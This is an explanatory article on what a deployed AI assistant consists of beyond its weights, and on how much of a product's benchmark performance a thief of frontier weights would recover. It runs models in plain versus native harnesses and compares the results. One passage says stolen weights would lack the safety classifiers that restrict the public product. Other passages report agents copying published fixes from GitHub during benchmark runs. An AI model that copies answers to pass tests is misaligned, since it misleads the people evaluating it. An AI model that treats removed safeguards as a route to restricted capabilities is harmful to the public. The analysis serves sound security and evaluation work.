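# What AI Products Contain Beyond a Model's Weights, and What a Thief of the Weights Would Lack

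## What a deployed AI assistant consists of besides one model's weights

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are software products built around a large language model, a neural network that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training and then leaves fixed. During pretraining, the model learns from a huge body of text. The developer then adjusts the same weights further in post-training, so that the model follows instructions, uses tools and declines some requests. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it and has the necessary computers can run the model without the developer's permission.

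People who use an assistant never interact with that file directly. Their words pass through other software on the way to the model, and the answer passes through more software on the way back. Some of this software only transfers text, some does work the model could not do alone, and some is itself a trained model. A thief's gain from the weights therefore depends on how much of the assistant's ability comes from the file and how much comes from everything around it.

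### One request, step by step

Suppose a user uploads a year of electricity meter readings and asks whether a tariff that a supplier announced last week would save money. Products differ in which of the following parts they have and in what order they run them.

The message first goes through an input filter, usually a safety classifier, which is a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. The filter would pass a question about tariffs but might flag one about a virus, and the product can then do something other than refuse. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes "fallbacks", in which the system switches to a less capable model after a biology-related query. Anthropic loosened this filter in August 2026 and, in its own tests, cut such fallbacks by about 85%. After that, users who had selected Fable 5 and asked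 everyday questions about lab results or symptoms would more often get its answer instead of the less capable model's.

The next component may be a router, which decides which of several models answers a request. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chooses between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needs and what the user explicitly asks for. Once a user reached the usage limit, a smaller version of each model took over. "GPT-5" therefore referred to at least four models and a router. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as users switching models by hand. The company was already planning to combine these abilities in one model, so the 2025 arrangement is only an example and should not be taken to describe its current products.

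Once the router has picked a model, the harness first assembles one long text for it. A harness, which many sources call a "scaffold", is the software around a model that feeds it context, runs its tool calls and determines when to stop. The text starts with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which the user normally does not see. Descriptions of the available tools follow, then any notes the product has stored about this user, the conversation so far, and finally the new question with the meter readings. The whole text must fit into the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can process at one time.

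The weights are used only in the model call, which *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) writes as *y = LM(c)*, where LM is a learned function that turns a context *c* into an output *y*. In *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Trivedy (2026) lists things a model cannot do out of the box, including keeping durable state between interactions, executing code and accessing current information. Even an ordinary chat needs a loop around the model that records earlier messages and adds each new one.

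The tariff appeared last week, after the model's training ended, so the weights contain nothing about it. A well-trained model responds with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and the input to pass to it. Here, the tool call requests a web search for the supplier's new prices. The text has no effect by itself. The harness detects it, runs the search, adds the results to the context and calls the model again. This cycle of tool calls and results is called the agent loop.

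The search depends on an index of the web that somebody has to build and update. The search may return a long document of terms and conditions, which the harness can pass to a helper model, typically a cheaper one, to pick out the unit prices. The main model then writes a short program that applies the prices to the meter readings. The harness runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and sends the total back to the main model.

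On longer jobs, the harness also manages the conversation history. Current models often write out private reasoning before they act, and a harness can keep that reasoning in the conversation from one step to the next (retained reasoning) or discard it. When the history is about to exceed the context window, the harness can replace it with a summary so that work can continue (compaction).

The loop ends when the model answers without making another tool call, or when the harness reaches a limit on steps or cost. An output filter, often another safety classifier, checks the answer before the user sees it. The product may also save a memory in a file or database, such as a note that this user heats with electricity, and insert it into later conversations. The conversation doesn't change the weights. Trivedy points out that without access to the weights, the only way to add knowledge to a model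 is through its context.

Answering one ordinary question can use up to four trained models besides the main one (two classifiers, a router and a helper), as well as a search index, a sandbox and a database, none of which a thief would get with the main model's weights.

### From compound systems to "agent = model + harness"

The idea of studying such an assembly in its own right goes back to *The Shift from Models to Compound AI Systems*, an essay that Matei Zaharia, Omar Khattab and nine colleagues published on the Berkeley AI Research blog on 18 February 2024. They observed that the best AI results came increasingly from "compound systems with multiple components, not just monolithic models" (quoted in afairless, 2024, *What I Read*). Databricks' *What Are Compound AI Systems?* takes from the essay its definition of a compound AI system as one that tackles AI tasks by combining multiple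 interacting components. The essay is not about theft, but if part of a leading result comes from the way the components work together, someone who copies one component gets only part of that result.

How much the components outside the weights contribute changes over time, because developers train into their models what they first built around them. *AI System to Model Innovation*, from Georgetown University's policy research centre CSET, treats research communities that work on compound systems as early indicators of what frontier models will be able to do later. Trivedy likewise expects that as models get better at planning and at checking their own work, some of what the harness does today will move into the model. Weights stolen in late 2026 may therefore contain abilities that needed components outside the model when the Berkeley essay appeared.

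*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase in its title to February 2026, when the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto used it in passing. It credits Trivedy, who writes for the agent-software company LangChain, with popularising the formula "agent = model + harness". Trivedy defines the harness broadly: "If you're not the model, you're the harness." This includes system prompts, tools, sandboxes, the routing between models and the code for compaction. *Harness Engineering* also counts everything except the model as the harness, and divides it into seven subsystems. According to *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), Anthropic's documentation makes the same distinction for its coding product, describing Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

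This division is sensible for people building agents but too coarse for judging a theft. It puts a hundred-line loop in the same category as a router that OpenAI trained on its own customers' behaviour. A competent programmer can write the loop, but training the router requires data from those customers. The narrower sense of "harness" given above, which is close to the one in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, avoids this problem because it excludes the other trained models and the search index, which can then be counted separately.

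Harnesses in the narrow sense still vary a great deal. A native harness is the one that a model's developer ships with it, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. A generic harness is a simple one that nobody built for any particular model, often with a command line as its only tool. (Benchmark designers use the word differently again. As Barbaste and colleagues note, an evaluation harness wraps a whole agent in order to run it against test tasks.)

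### Model and system in EU law

The EU's AI Act places some duties on providers of models and others on providers of systems. According to recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, AI models are essential components of AI systems, but "they do not constitute AI systems on their own"; they need further components, "such as for example a user interface". The recital, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, also lists ways of placing a general-purpose model on the market, including a programming interface, a direct download and a physical copy, so a company can hand over a model as a file.

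Under Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The European Commission says AI agents will typically count as systems because they usually have some form of interface. Under Recital 100, a system becomes a general-purpose AI system when the model inside it enables it to serve a variety of purposes.

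By this reading, a thief of the weights has a model but not a system. However, the recital's own example of a missing component is a user interface, so adding a bare chat window would be enough to make the model a system. The legal distinction classifies artefacts without measuring how much capability comes from the model and how much from the other components.

The Act also doesn't list which parts belong to the model. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, of which they kept 37, and manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found that the definitions in those documents are often ambiguous and inconsistent, particularly at the boundary between model and system. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, which specifies exactly how those parameters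 turn an input into an output. A system consists of one or more models, an interface to an environment, and the configuration that connects these and any further components. To sort the contents of a product, they ask whether each item is a component of the system and whether it consists of trained parameters. By this test, the weights are part of the model, but the system prompt and a database that the product searches while answering are not. A small adapter that a company trains and attaches to a finished model also counts as part of the model, because it adjusts the model's parameters and has no use on its own.

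Filters are hard to classify. Sun and colleagues allow that a filter with trained parameters may in some cases be part of an AI model, but they also hold that trained parts form a single model when they work together on one inference and cannot do so separately. A classifier that reads a finished answer and approves or blocks it can work separately, so by their rule it seems to be a second model in the same system. It has its own weights, which a thief who took only the first model's weights file would not get.

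A US court case illustrates such a separation. Clearview AI sold a face-recognition service that combined an algorithm for comparing faces with a database that held more than 50 billion facial images by 2024. According to Sun and colleagues, its settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union restricted access to the database but not to the algorithm. Clearview could still sell the algorithm by itself in much of the country. A buyer of the algorithm alone would have a working model but would need to find facial images to use with it.

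Developers' own documents don't consistently separate the model from the product. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and has called the equivalent document a "system card" since GPT-4. Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind kept the title "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, but the document covers product-level safety filtering. A score that a company publishes under a model's name may therefore be for the model alone, the model in a particular harness, or a whole product, and readers can tell which only from the description of the test.

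### What the thief has and lacks

Suppose a thief copies only the finished, post-trained weights of one frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, and can run them. This is a generous assumption, because it grants the thief both the hardware and the architecture, without which, as Sun and colleagues stress, trained parameters cannot perform inference. We make it to separate the question of whether a thief could get the model working from the question of how a working model compares with the product it came from.

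A thief who copies the weights does not get anything else the developer has: the native harness, system prompt, search index, router, helper models, classifiers, stored memories, customers, or the next version of the model.

A thief who lacks a part of the product may still be able to replace it. Seven of the eleven coding harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues analyzed are open source, and the researchers could also read Claude Code's source from a circulating snapshot. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, could replace a missing helper model.

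Some of the parts a thief would lack are safeguards that the thief would not want. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two products "sharing identical model weights". Fable is open to the general public and has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) likewise describes their successors as the same underlying model. Someone who stole the weights behind Fable would therefore also have the weights behind Mythos, without the classifiers that restrict Fable. Any reluctance Anthropic trained into the weights would remain. The thief would also lack the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt, which improved the handling of harmful requests in Anthropic's tests.

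The missing parts matter to a thief only as far as they affect the work the model can do, which a list of them does little to show.

### Two ways to measure what the weights recover

Take a set of test tasks and three scores on it. *P* is the score of the full product. *S* is the score of the stolen weights in the thief's own harness. *E* is the score of the best model that the thief had earlier, also in the thief's own harness. Two ratios follow:

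recovered share = *S* / *P*

recovered gain = (*S* − *E*) / (*P* − *E*)

In a hypothetical example, the product scores 80, the stolen weights 70 and the earlier model 60. The recovered share is 70/80, or 87.5%. The recovered gain is (70 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 50%. Both figures describe the same theft, but the first makes it look more successful because it doesn't subtract the earlier model's score.

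The share overstates what the theft added because it includes what the thief could do before. The earlier model already reached 60/80, or 75%, of the product's score. Stealing the weights raised that figure by 12.5 points, half of the remaining gap to 100%. In general, the share exceeds the gain by *E*(*P* − *S*) / *P*(*P* − *E*), so it overstates the theft's contribution whenever the product beats the stolen weights and the earlier model scored above zero. The share also depends on where the scale begins. If the tasks were multiple-choice questions on which guessing earns 25 points, one could fairly subtract 25 from all three scores. The share would then fall to 45/55, about 82%, while the gain would stay at 50%.

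The gain has a weakness of its own, which is that it depends on who the thief is. These cases are all invented:

| Product (*P*) | Stolen weights (*S*) | Thief's earlier model (*E*) | Recovered share | Recovered gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 70 | 60 | 87.5% | 50% |
| 80 | 70 | 20 | 87.5% | 83% |
| 80 | 70 | 69 | 87.5% | 9% |
| 98 | 97 | 95 | 99% | 67% |

The first three rows have the same stolen weights and the same product. A thief who had almost nothing gets most of the way to matching the product, while a rival developer with a strong model of its own gains hardly anything. The share measures how good the thief's assistant would be, and the gain measures how much difference the theft made.

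Neither ratio has to stay between zero and 100%. *S* can exceed *P* if the thief's harness suits the tasks better than the developer's does. For example, Trivedy reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, Claude Opus 4.6 scored far lower in Claude Code than in some other harnesses. A bad enough harness could also push *S* below *E* and make the gain negative. Because all three scores count completed tasks, neither ratio measures what the product earns.

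Both ratios stop being informative in the last row of the table. Scores vary by chance, and rerunning the same model in the same harness on the same tasks shows by how much. Suppose reruns shift a score by one point either way, and only *S* varies. The gain in the first row then falls between 45% and 55%, which is tolerable. In the last row it falls between 33% and 100%, because only three points separate the product from the earlier model. The share barely moves in that row, but even the earlier model, which owes nothing to the theft, has a share of 97%. All three score almost the same because they can do almost every task, so a share of 99% mostly reflects how easy the test was.

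## How well stolen weights would work in a plain agent loop

Nobody publishes the score a thief gets from stolen weights, the *S* in the recovered share, but researchers often run the same model in its native harness and in a generic one. The generic score is a good stand-in for *S*, and dividing it by the native score gives a recovered share for the harness alone. The stand-in is imperfect because outsiders reach a closed model through the developer's servers, where other parts of the product may still be active, and because almost all the published comparisons concern programming, which automatic tests can grade.

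### What a coding harness contains

Barbaste and colleagues studied eleven coding harnesses and recorded the smallest and largest form of each of a harness's seven subsystems. OpenHands, Hermes, Aider, Pi and mini-SWE-agent are open-source projects that work with models from many developers.

| Subsystem | What it does | Smallest form | Largest form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Alternates model calls and actions; decides when to stop | mini-SWE-agent: a plain loop around one tool | OpenHands: a permanent log of every event, from which a run can restart or branch |
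| Model connection | Builds the prompt and sends it in the provider's format | mini-SWE-agent: one library call and one template | Hermes: five hand-written connections and profiles for 29 providers |
| Tools | Define and carry out what the agent can do | mini-SWE-agent: a command line | Claude Code: 43 tools, some of which load only on demand |
| Memory and context | Decides what fills the context window and what persists | mini-SWE-agent: a message list that only grows | Codex: notes that the agent keeps from one session to the next |
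| Safety and permissions | Allows, blocks or asks about actions | mini-SWE-agent: limits on cost and steps | Codex: policy rules, a model that reviews approvals, and a sandbox for three operating systems |
| Orchestration | Starts and coordinates further agents | Aider: none | Claude Code: agents that start agents of their own |
| Extensibility | Lets users add abilities | mini-SWE-agent: ordinary Python interfaces | Codex: plugins from a marketplace |

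*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness differently, into six parts. Stored state and verification each have their own part, and extensibility has none. Neither list shows which parts raise a model's score.

A harness's size is also a poor guide to how much it helps a model finish tasks. The whole mini-SWE-agent package has about 5,000 lines of code, with about 100 in its central loop, while Codex had grown to roughly 1.1 million lines by July 2026. Much of the extra code has nothing to do with finishing a task. About three-fifths of OpenCode, another open-source harness, consists of terminal, web and desktop clients and the like, and Codex includes a voice feature that no coding benchmark would measure. Barbaste and colleagues conclude that the small harness reaches about the same scores as the large ones. Their evidence is weak, since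 the scores came from the developers themselves, who used different models at different times.

### One pass through mini-SWE-agent

A thief who wanted a plain agent loop would not even have to write one, because mini-SWE-agent is free to download. Suppose the task is a bug report about a date parser that crashes on 29 February. The harness fills in two templates, one with general instructions and one with the bug report, and puts both at the start of a message list. Then the loop begins:

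1. The harness checks whether the run has reached a limit on cost, steps or time.
2. It sends the entire message list to the model.
3. The model replies with some text and a shell command, perhaps one that searches the code for the parser.
4. The harness adds the reply to the list, runs the command and adds the command's output too.
5. Unless the latest message is an exit message, the harness goes back to the first step.

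On later passes the model might open the file, rewrite a few lines with another shell command, run the project's tests, read the error and try again. The agent has no editing or search tool. The 2025 version picked commands out of the model's text (Gulati, 2025, *Notes on mini-swe-agent*), so the model did not need to be able to produce formal tool calls. Earlier versions could loop forever on malformed replies, but a more recent addition stops the run after several in a row.

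mini-SWE-agent runs every command in a fresh process. If the model changes directory in one command, the next command still starts in the original directory, but edits to files persist. According to the project's own description, using fresh processes makes the agent much more stable, because no long-lived shell session can hang or get into a strange state.

The message list is simple too, but long tasks use many tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that token use grows quadratically because each call sends the whole history again. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, a run of 10 steps re-sends 45,000 tokens of history in total, and a run of 100 steps re-sends 4.95 million, about 110 times as many.

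Eventually the history no longer fits in the context window. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compares the source code of 13 coding agents and reports that only mini-SWE-agent has no form of compaction and that it crashes at this point. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) reports that three larger products, Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, check the length of the history after each tool result and compact it if necessary. Apart from that check, their basic cycle is the same as that of the 100-line program.

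SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can resolve real issues from software projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, uses mini-SWE-agent for a separate leaderboard. Its maintainers wanted to compare models on equal terms, without crediting a model for elaborate software built around it. Scores on such leaderboards approximate *S*.

### The argument that the harness matters more than the model

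In May 2026, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argued that the harness often affects results more than the model does. They limit the claim to long tasks, which require many steps and some recovery from errors, and to frontier models of comparable ability. Write *B(M, H)* for the benchmark score of model *M* in harness *H*. They compare two variances:

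*HV(M)* = the variance of *B(M, H)* across harnesses, for one model

*MV(H)* = the variance of *B(M, H)* across models, for one harness

Zhang and colleagues argue, partly on theoretical grounds, that *HV* is often as large as *MV* or larger. A model has access only to what the harness puts in its context, including any information from earlier steps and any report of a mistake. They infer that error recovery is a property of the harness, and that improving the model cannot make up for missing feedback.

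The premises are right, but the conclusion overstates how much they count against a plain loop. Mini-SWE-agent passes every error message to the model, so the model does get feedback. The loop has no separate component to check the work, but a capable model can check its own work by running tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that, for the same harness, programming language and length of run, the odds of success were about twice as high when the model ran tests after its last edit. This held for all three models studied. It is a correlation, but the model itself decides whether to run those tests.

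The empirical part of the case is stronger. Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human reviewers had screened. They ran each combination twice and averaged the scores. The minimal harness did not compress the history or handle failed tool calls. The improved one did both, and the full one also checked each step, watched for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

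| Harness | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2.6 | *MV* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 55.0 | 52.5 | 52.0 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 58.5 | 56.5 | 59.0 | 1.17 |
| Full | 63.5 | 65.5 | 60.5 | 4.22 |
| *HV* | 12.17 | 29.56 | 13.72 | |

The average *HV* is 18.48 and the average *MV* is 2.37, a ratio of 7.8. The ranking of the models also changed with the harness. On these numbers, the harness accounts for about 88% of the variance among the nine scores, the model for 3%, and the interaction between them for the remaining 9%. The interaction arises when a harness helps some models more than others.

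If the full harness were the product and the minimal one the thief's, the thief would recover 80% of the product's score with GLM-5.1, 87% with GPT-5.4 and 86% with Kimi K2.6. Zhang and colleagues also collect cases from public leaderboards, some of which fall in the same range. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% in the standardised SEAL harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a share of 83%. Grok 4 solved 58.6% of SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent, the older and larger relative of mini-SWE-agent. Its developer, xAI, reported 72% to 75% in its own harness, so the share is roughly 80%.

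Stolen weights can reach 83% of the product's score and still be only a small improvement on the model a thief already had. In the SEAL harness, the six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9%. A thief who already had the weakest of the six and then stole Opus 4.5 would move from 41.0% to 45.9%, while the product scored 55.4%. The recovered gain would be 34%, or 4.9 of the 14.4 points between the weakest model and the product.

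The largest gaps come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs models in shared harnesses. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in HAL's Generalist harness. GPT-5 dropped from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's score fell by nearly 48 points. If gaps like these were typical, a thief with an ordinary harness might get less than half of what the weights could do.

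### Harness swaps compared with reruns

Almost all of the leaderboard figures come from one run per model and harness. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (October 2026), Liu and Han asked how much of the gap in scores between harnesses would appear from rerunning the same harness. They ran seven models, Claude Opus 5.5 and six from Chinese developers, in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. A compatibility layer let Claude Code work with the six Chinese models.

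Their tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. The Hard45 set has the 45 tasks that reviewers had rated at an hour or more of human work, and the Pool447 set has the other 447 usable tasks. During the final runs, the agents could reach the model but nothing else on the internet, because in early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts.

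The average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 points over the four models that ran on pool447, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. On hard45, it was 0.4 points over all seven models. Yet the two harnesses differ greatly in what they add. In one set of runs, Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions took up about 16,600 tokens of every call, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent.

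Liu and Han also counted the tasks that were solved in one run but failed in another. On hard45, the median rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%. The same model mostly edited the same files whichever harness it ran in.

Opus 5.5 is the closest match to a stolen frontier model, because Claude Code is its native harness. On hard45 it solved 36, 37 and 36 tasks in three Claude Code runs, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the 391 tasks of pool447 that all three harnesses completed, it scored 95.1% in Claude Code and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. The recovered share, which is the mini-SWE-agent score divided by the Claude Code score, is therefore 98% on the easier pool447 tasks and about 102% on hard45, where the excess over 100% is well within chance.

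Liu and Han also tested Claude Code with some of its tools removed. With Claude Opus 5, an unmodified recent version solved 36, 35 and 35 of the hard45 tasks in three runs. It solved 36 and 37 in two runs without the file-editing tools, and 34 without the command line. A release from September 2025, a year older than the others, also solved 34. It cost less than half as much per task, mainly because it did not turn on the model's extended reasoning by default. A year of work on one of the best-known harnesses thus made no detectable difference to how many of these tasks the model could do. With only 45 tasks, though, even a true difference of 13 percentage points would be statistically significant only about half the time, so the test rules out only a very large difference.

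One exception was Qwen3.8-27B on pool447, where OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points. OpenCode limits the length of each model response, and it did not ask the model to continue when a response was cut off. This ended 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. Another exception was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on hard45, where OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs, though the two were less than 2 points apart on pool447. Because the worst harness for one model was the best for another, a thief couldn't choose a harness from a general ranking and would have to test the stolen model in several.

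Cost varied more across harnesses than success did. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much per task as the cheapest, with no detectable improvement. With Opus 5.5, the difference was only 8%. The simplest harness isn't always the cheapest. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent averaged 141 steps, compared with Claude Code's 104, and because its history grew with each step, it used the most tokens of any harness. A thief with limited hardware would complete fewer tasks per day with a harness that uses more tokens per task.

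Two other comparisons support the same conclusion. Dan and colleagues, at Scale AI and Reflection AI, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, then ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on the remaining 642.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

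Inkling is the exception here, and it did poorly in Pi, which has more tools than mini-SWE-agent. With every model, mini-SWE-agent's single-tool loop scored within 2 points of the best harness. Scores this close to 100% leave little room for a harness to help, but results were similar on a subset of 51 harder tasks. GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 of them in every harness, and with Kimi K3, mini-SWE-agent tied for the best score.

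In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models on 50 command-line tasks, once in each of the harnesses Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands. Success rates for the same model differed between harnesses by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest gap was of borderline statistical significance. The harnesses failed in different ways with both models. Goose tended to stop when stuck, OpenHands to run out of turns or submit a wrong solution, and OpenCode to run out of time.

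Their headline figure, a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task between OpenCode and Goose, is somewhat doubtful. For one of the models, Goose's total works out at about 750 tokens per turn, which is less than the opening instructions of mini-SWE-agent alone. Goose reports only a single total, which probably leaves out most of the history that a harness resends with each call. Liu and Han priced each kind of token separately, so their three- to four-fold difference is more reliable.

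### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of what to compare, since a variance ratio depends on the models and harnesses included. Zhang and colleagues chose three models because they were close together on a leaderboard, and three harnesses because they differed in specific ways. These choices favour a large *HV* and a small *MV*. The researchers acknowledge that the ratio of 7.8 is not universal.

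Dan and colleagues also split up the variance in success across single attempts in their own data. The task explained 31.7%, the model 2.65%, the harness 0.29% and the interaction 0.36%, while 65% was unexplained. Averaging over tasks largely removes the task and unexplained parts. Of what remains, the model accounts for about 80%, the harness for 9% and the interaction for 11%. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, the harness accounted for 88% and the model for 3%. The model mattered more in Dan and colleagues' data because Inkling was clearly weaker than the other two models and all three harnesses were finished products.

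Chance explains part of the grid too. If reruns there change 13% of outcomes, as they did for Liu and Han, then an average of two runs over 100 tasks has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. The best and worst scores of three identical models would typically differ by about 3 points. The real models' scores differ by 3.0, 2.5 and 5.0 points in the three harnesses, which is barely enough to distinguish the models, so the changes in ranking mean little. The harness differences of 8.5 to 13 points are too large to be explained by chance.

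A likelier explanation is the limit of 50 steps per task. In Liu and Han's runs on hard45, where the limit was 300, two of the models averaged between 55 and 141 steps depending on the harness. Under a tight limit, wasted steps leave fewer for the task, so a harness that prevents waste will score higher. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, but if it is right, a thief could recover some of the difference by letting the model run longer.

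Results from single runs have been misleading in careful research as well as on leaderboards. In Liu and Han's first round, HY4-Preview solved five more hard tasks in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, but in the second round it solved 24 in each. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on pool447, the same two harnesses differed by 0.2 points in one run and 3.4 in the next, and the second result alone would have been statistically significant.

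Some of the largest gaps probably reflect badly set up harnesses. Liu and Han cite a study by Zheng and colleagues in which one harness, running the same model, scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. OpenCode downloads a search program the first time it needs one. On machines without internet access the download failed, and the share of hard tasks OpenCode solved with one model was 11 percentage points lower than when the researchers had installed the program in advance. HAL's Generalist harness, under which GPT-5 fell to 12%, may also have suited these tasks poorly. A careless thief could lose this much performance, but somebody with a working frontier model would notice it failing easy tasks and could try a different harness within hours.

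Internet access may have widened the gaps on older benchmarks. While preparing their version of SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed, and it passed only 237 of those once they blocked the site. A harness with web tools makes such copying easier. It is unclear whether copying contributed to Opus 4.5's 9.5-point advantage in Claude Code, but that comparison used the old tasks.

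A plain loop's clearest weakness is long tasks. Liu and Han ran Qwen3.8-27B with a context window of 131,000 tokens. In mini-SWE-agent, the model overflowed that window in 11 of 45 attempts on the hard tasks, against 18 of 447 on the easier ones. The harnesses with compaction lost at most one attempt this way. But the other harnesses solved only three of those 11 hard tasks, so solving all three would have added only 6.7 points to mini-SWE-agent's score on the hard tasks.

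Stronger models run into this less often on the same work. Opus 5 needed only about 30 steps for a typical hard45 task. But only three tasks in the set were rated at more than four hours of human work, and none of these experiments included a project lasting days. The finding that a plain loop does nearly as well as a product therefore applies to tasks of up to a few hours. According to Liu and Han, *Agents' Last Exam*, which aims at longer professional work, still found more variation between models than between harnesses. They report that scores spanned 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness and 4.9 points across five harnesses around one model. Those scores also came mostly from single runs.

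### Native and generic scores for current models

The most direct evidence on recent frontier models comes from Ramp, a financial-software company that ran coding agents both in their native harnesses and in a generic one with only a command line. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, November 2026) reanalysed the results and listed the models that lost the most and the least in the generic harness. The last column is the generic score divided by the native one.

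| Model | Native | Generic | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.4% | 73.0% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.8% | 71.2% | 105% |
| Muse Wonder | 58.6% | 57.8% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 70.4% | 60.6% | 86% |
| Grok 4.7 | 64.4% | 55.4% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 52.4% | 42.6% | 81% |

Fable 5.2, the strongest model in the table, lost almost nothing, and Opus 5.5 did better without Claude Code. micjm plotted 13 models' changes in score against their results on a general ability index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and found that more capable models tended to lose less in the generic harness.

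The trend for more able models to need their harness less is weak. Its p-value is 0.051, so if ability made no difference, chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about one time in twenty. Ability explains about 30% of the variation (R² = 0.304). Muse Wonder and GPT-6.1 Terra have almost the same score on the index, 41 and 42, yet one lost 0.8 points and the other 9.8. The trend is therefore not a reliable rule for judging thefts, though it suggests that the models most worth stealing need their harness least.

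The developer may matter as much as the model's ability. OpenAI models had two of the three largest losses, and Anthropic models had two of the three smallest. The same pattern would appear if OpenAI had fitted its models more closely to its own harness during training. Six models chosen from the extremes can't settle which explanation is right.

The difference matters a lot to a thief who already has a decent model. Suppose that model scores 57.8% in the generic harness, as Muse Wonder does. Stealing Fable 5.2 would raise the score to 73.0%, compared with 73.4% for the full product, so the thief would get 97% of the product's improvement over the model they had. Stealing GPT-6.1 Terra would raise the score only to 60.6%, compared with 70.4% for the product. The thief would get 22% of the improvement, although the stolen model would still reach 86% of the product's score. They would have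 good reason to try Terra in another harness before giving up on it, starting with OpenAI's own Codex, which is open source.

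## Keeping reasoning and compressing history in long tasks

On coding tasks of up to a few hours, a plain loop scores about as well as a finished product. The harness mattered much more on puzzle games in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. The two harnesses differed mainly in how much of the model's earlier work they put back into its context.

### Why a model forgets between calls

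A model's weights stay fixed while it works, so nothing it figures out in one call reaches the next unless the harness sends it again. OpenAI's Codex, like mini-SWE-agent, resends the whole history with every call, so OpenAI's servers don't have to store the conversation. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that this history includes the reasoning that preceded each tool call.

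Each new prompt resends the previous one as an exact copy at its start, so the server can reuse the computation it has already done for that part. With this prompt caching, the computation needed to run the model grows in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of with its square.

OpenAI does not give customers the full text of a model's reasoning. Codex receives a readable summary and an encrypted copy, and it sends the encrypted copy back with the next call so the server can decrypt it for the model. A harness that skips this step still runs, but the model begins every call without its earlier reasoning.

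### From discarded reasoning to compaction

Suppose a model playing an unfamiliar game infers on move 40 that stepping on a red tile opens a door. The information available to the model on later moves depends on how the harness handles its history.

If the harness discards reasoning, the history available to the model on move 41 shows that it stepped on the red tile, perhaps with a short note, but not what it concluded. The model has to deduce the rule again or play without it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, which spent a long time on each move and made little progress.

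Rolling truncation also removes the evidence, because the harness deletes the oldest messages once the history passes a fixed limit. In the harness that OpenAI examined, the limit was 175,000 characters. Each game board is a 64-by-64 grid that takes up at least 4,096 characters, so at most 42 boards fit. Within about 40 moves, the harness has deleted the board that showed the door opening.

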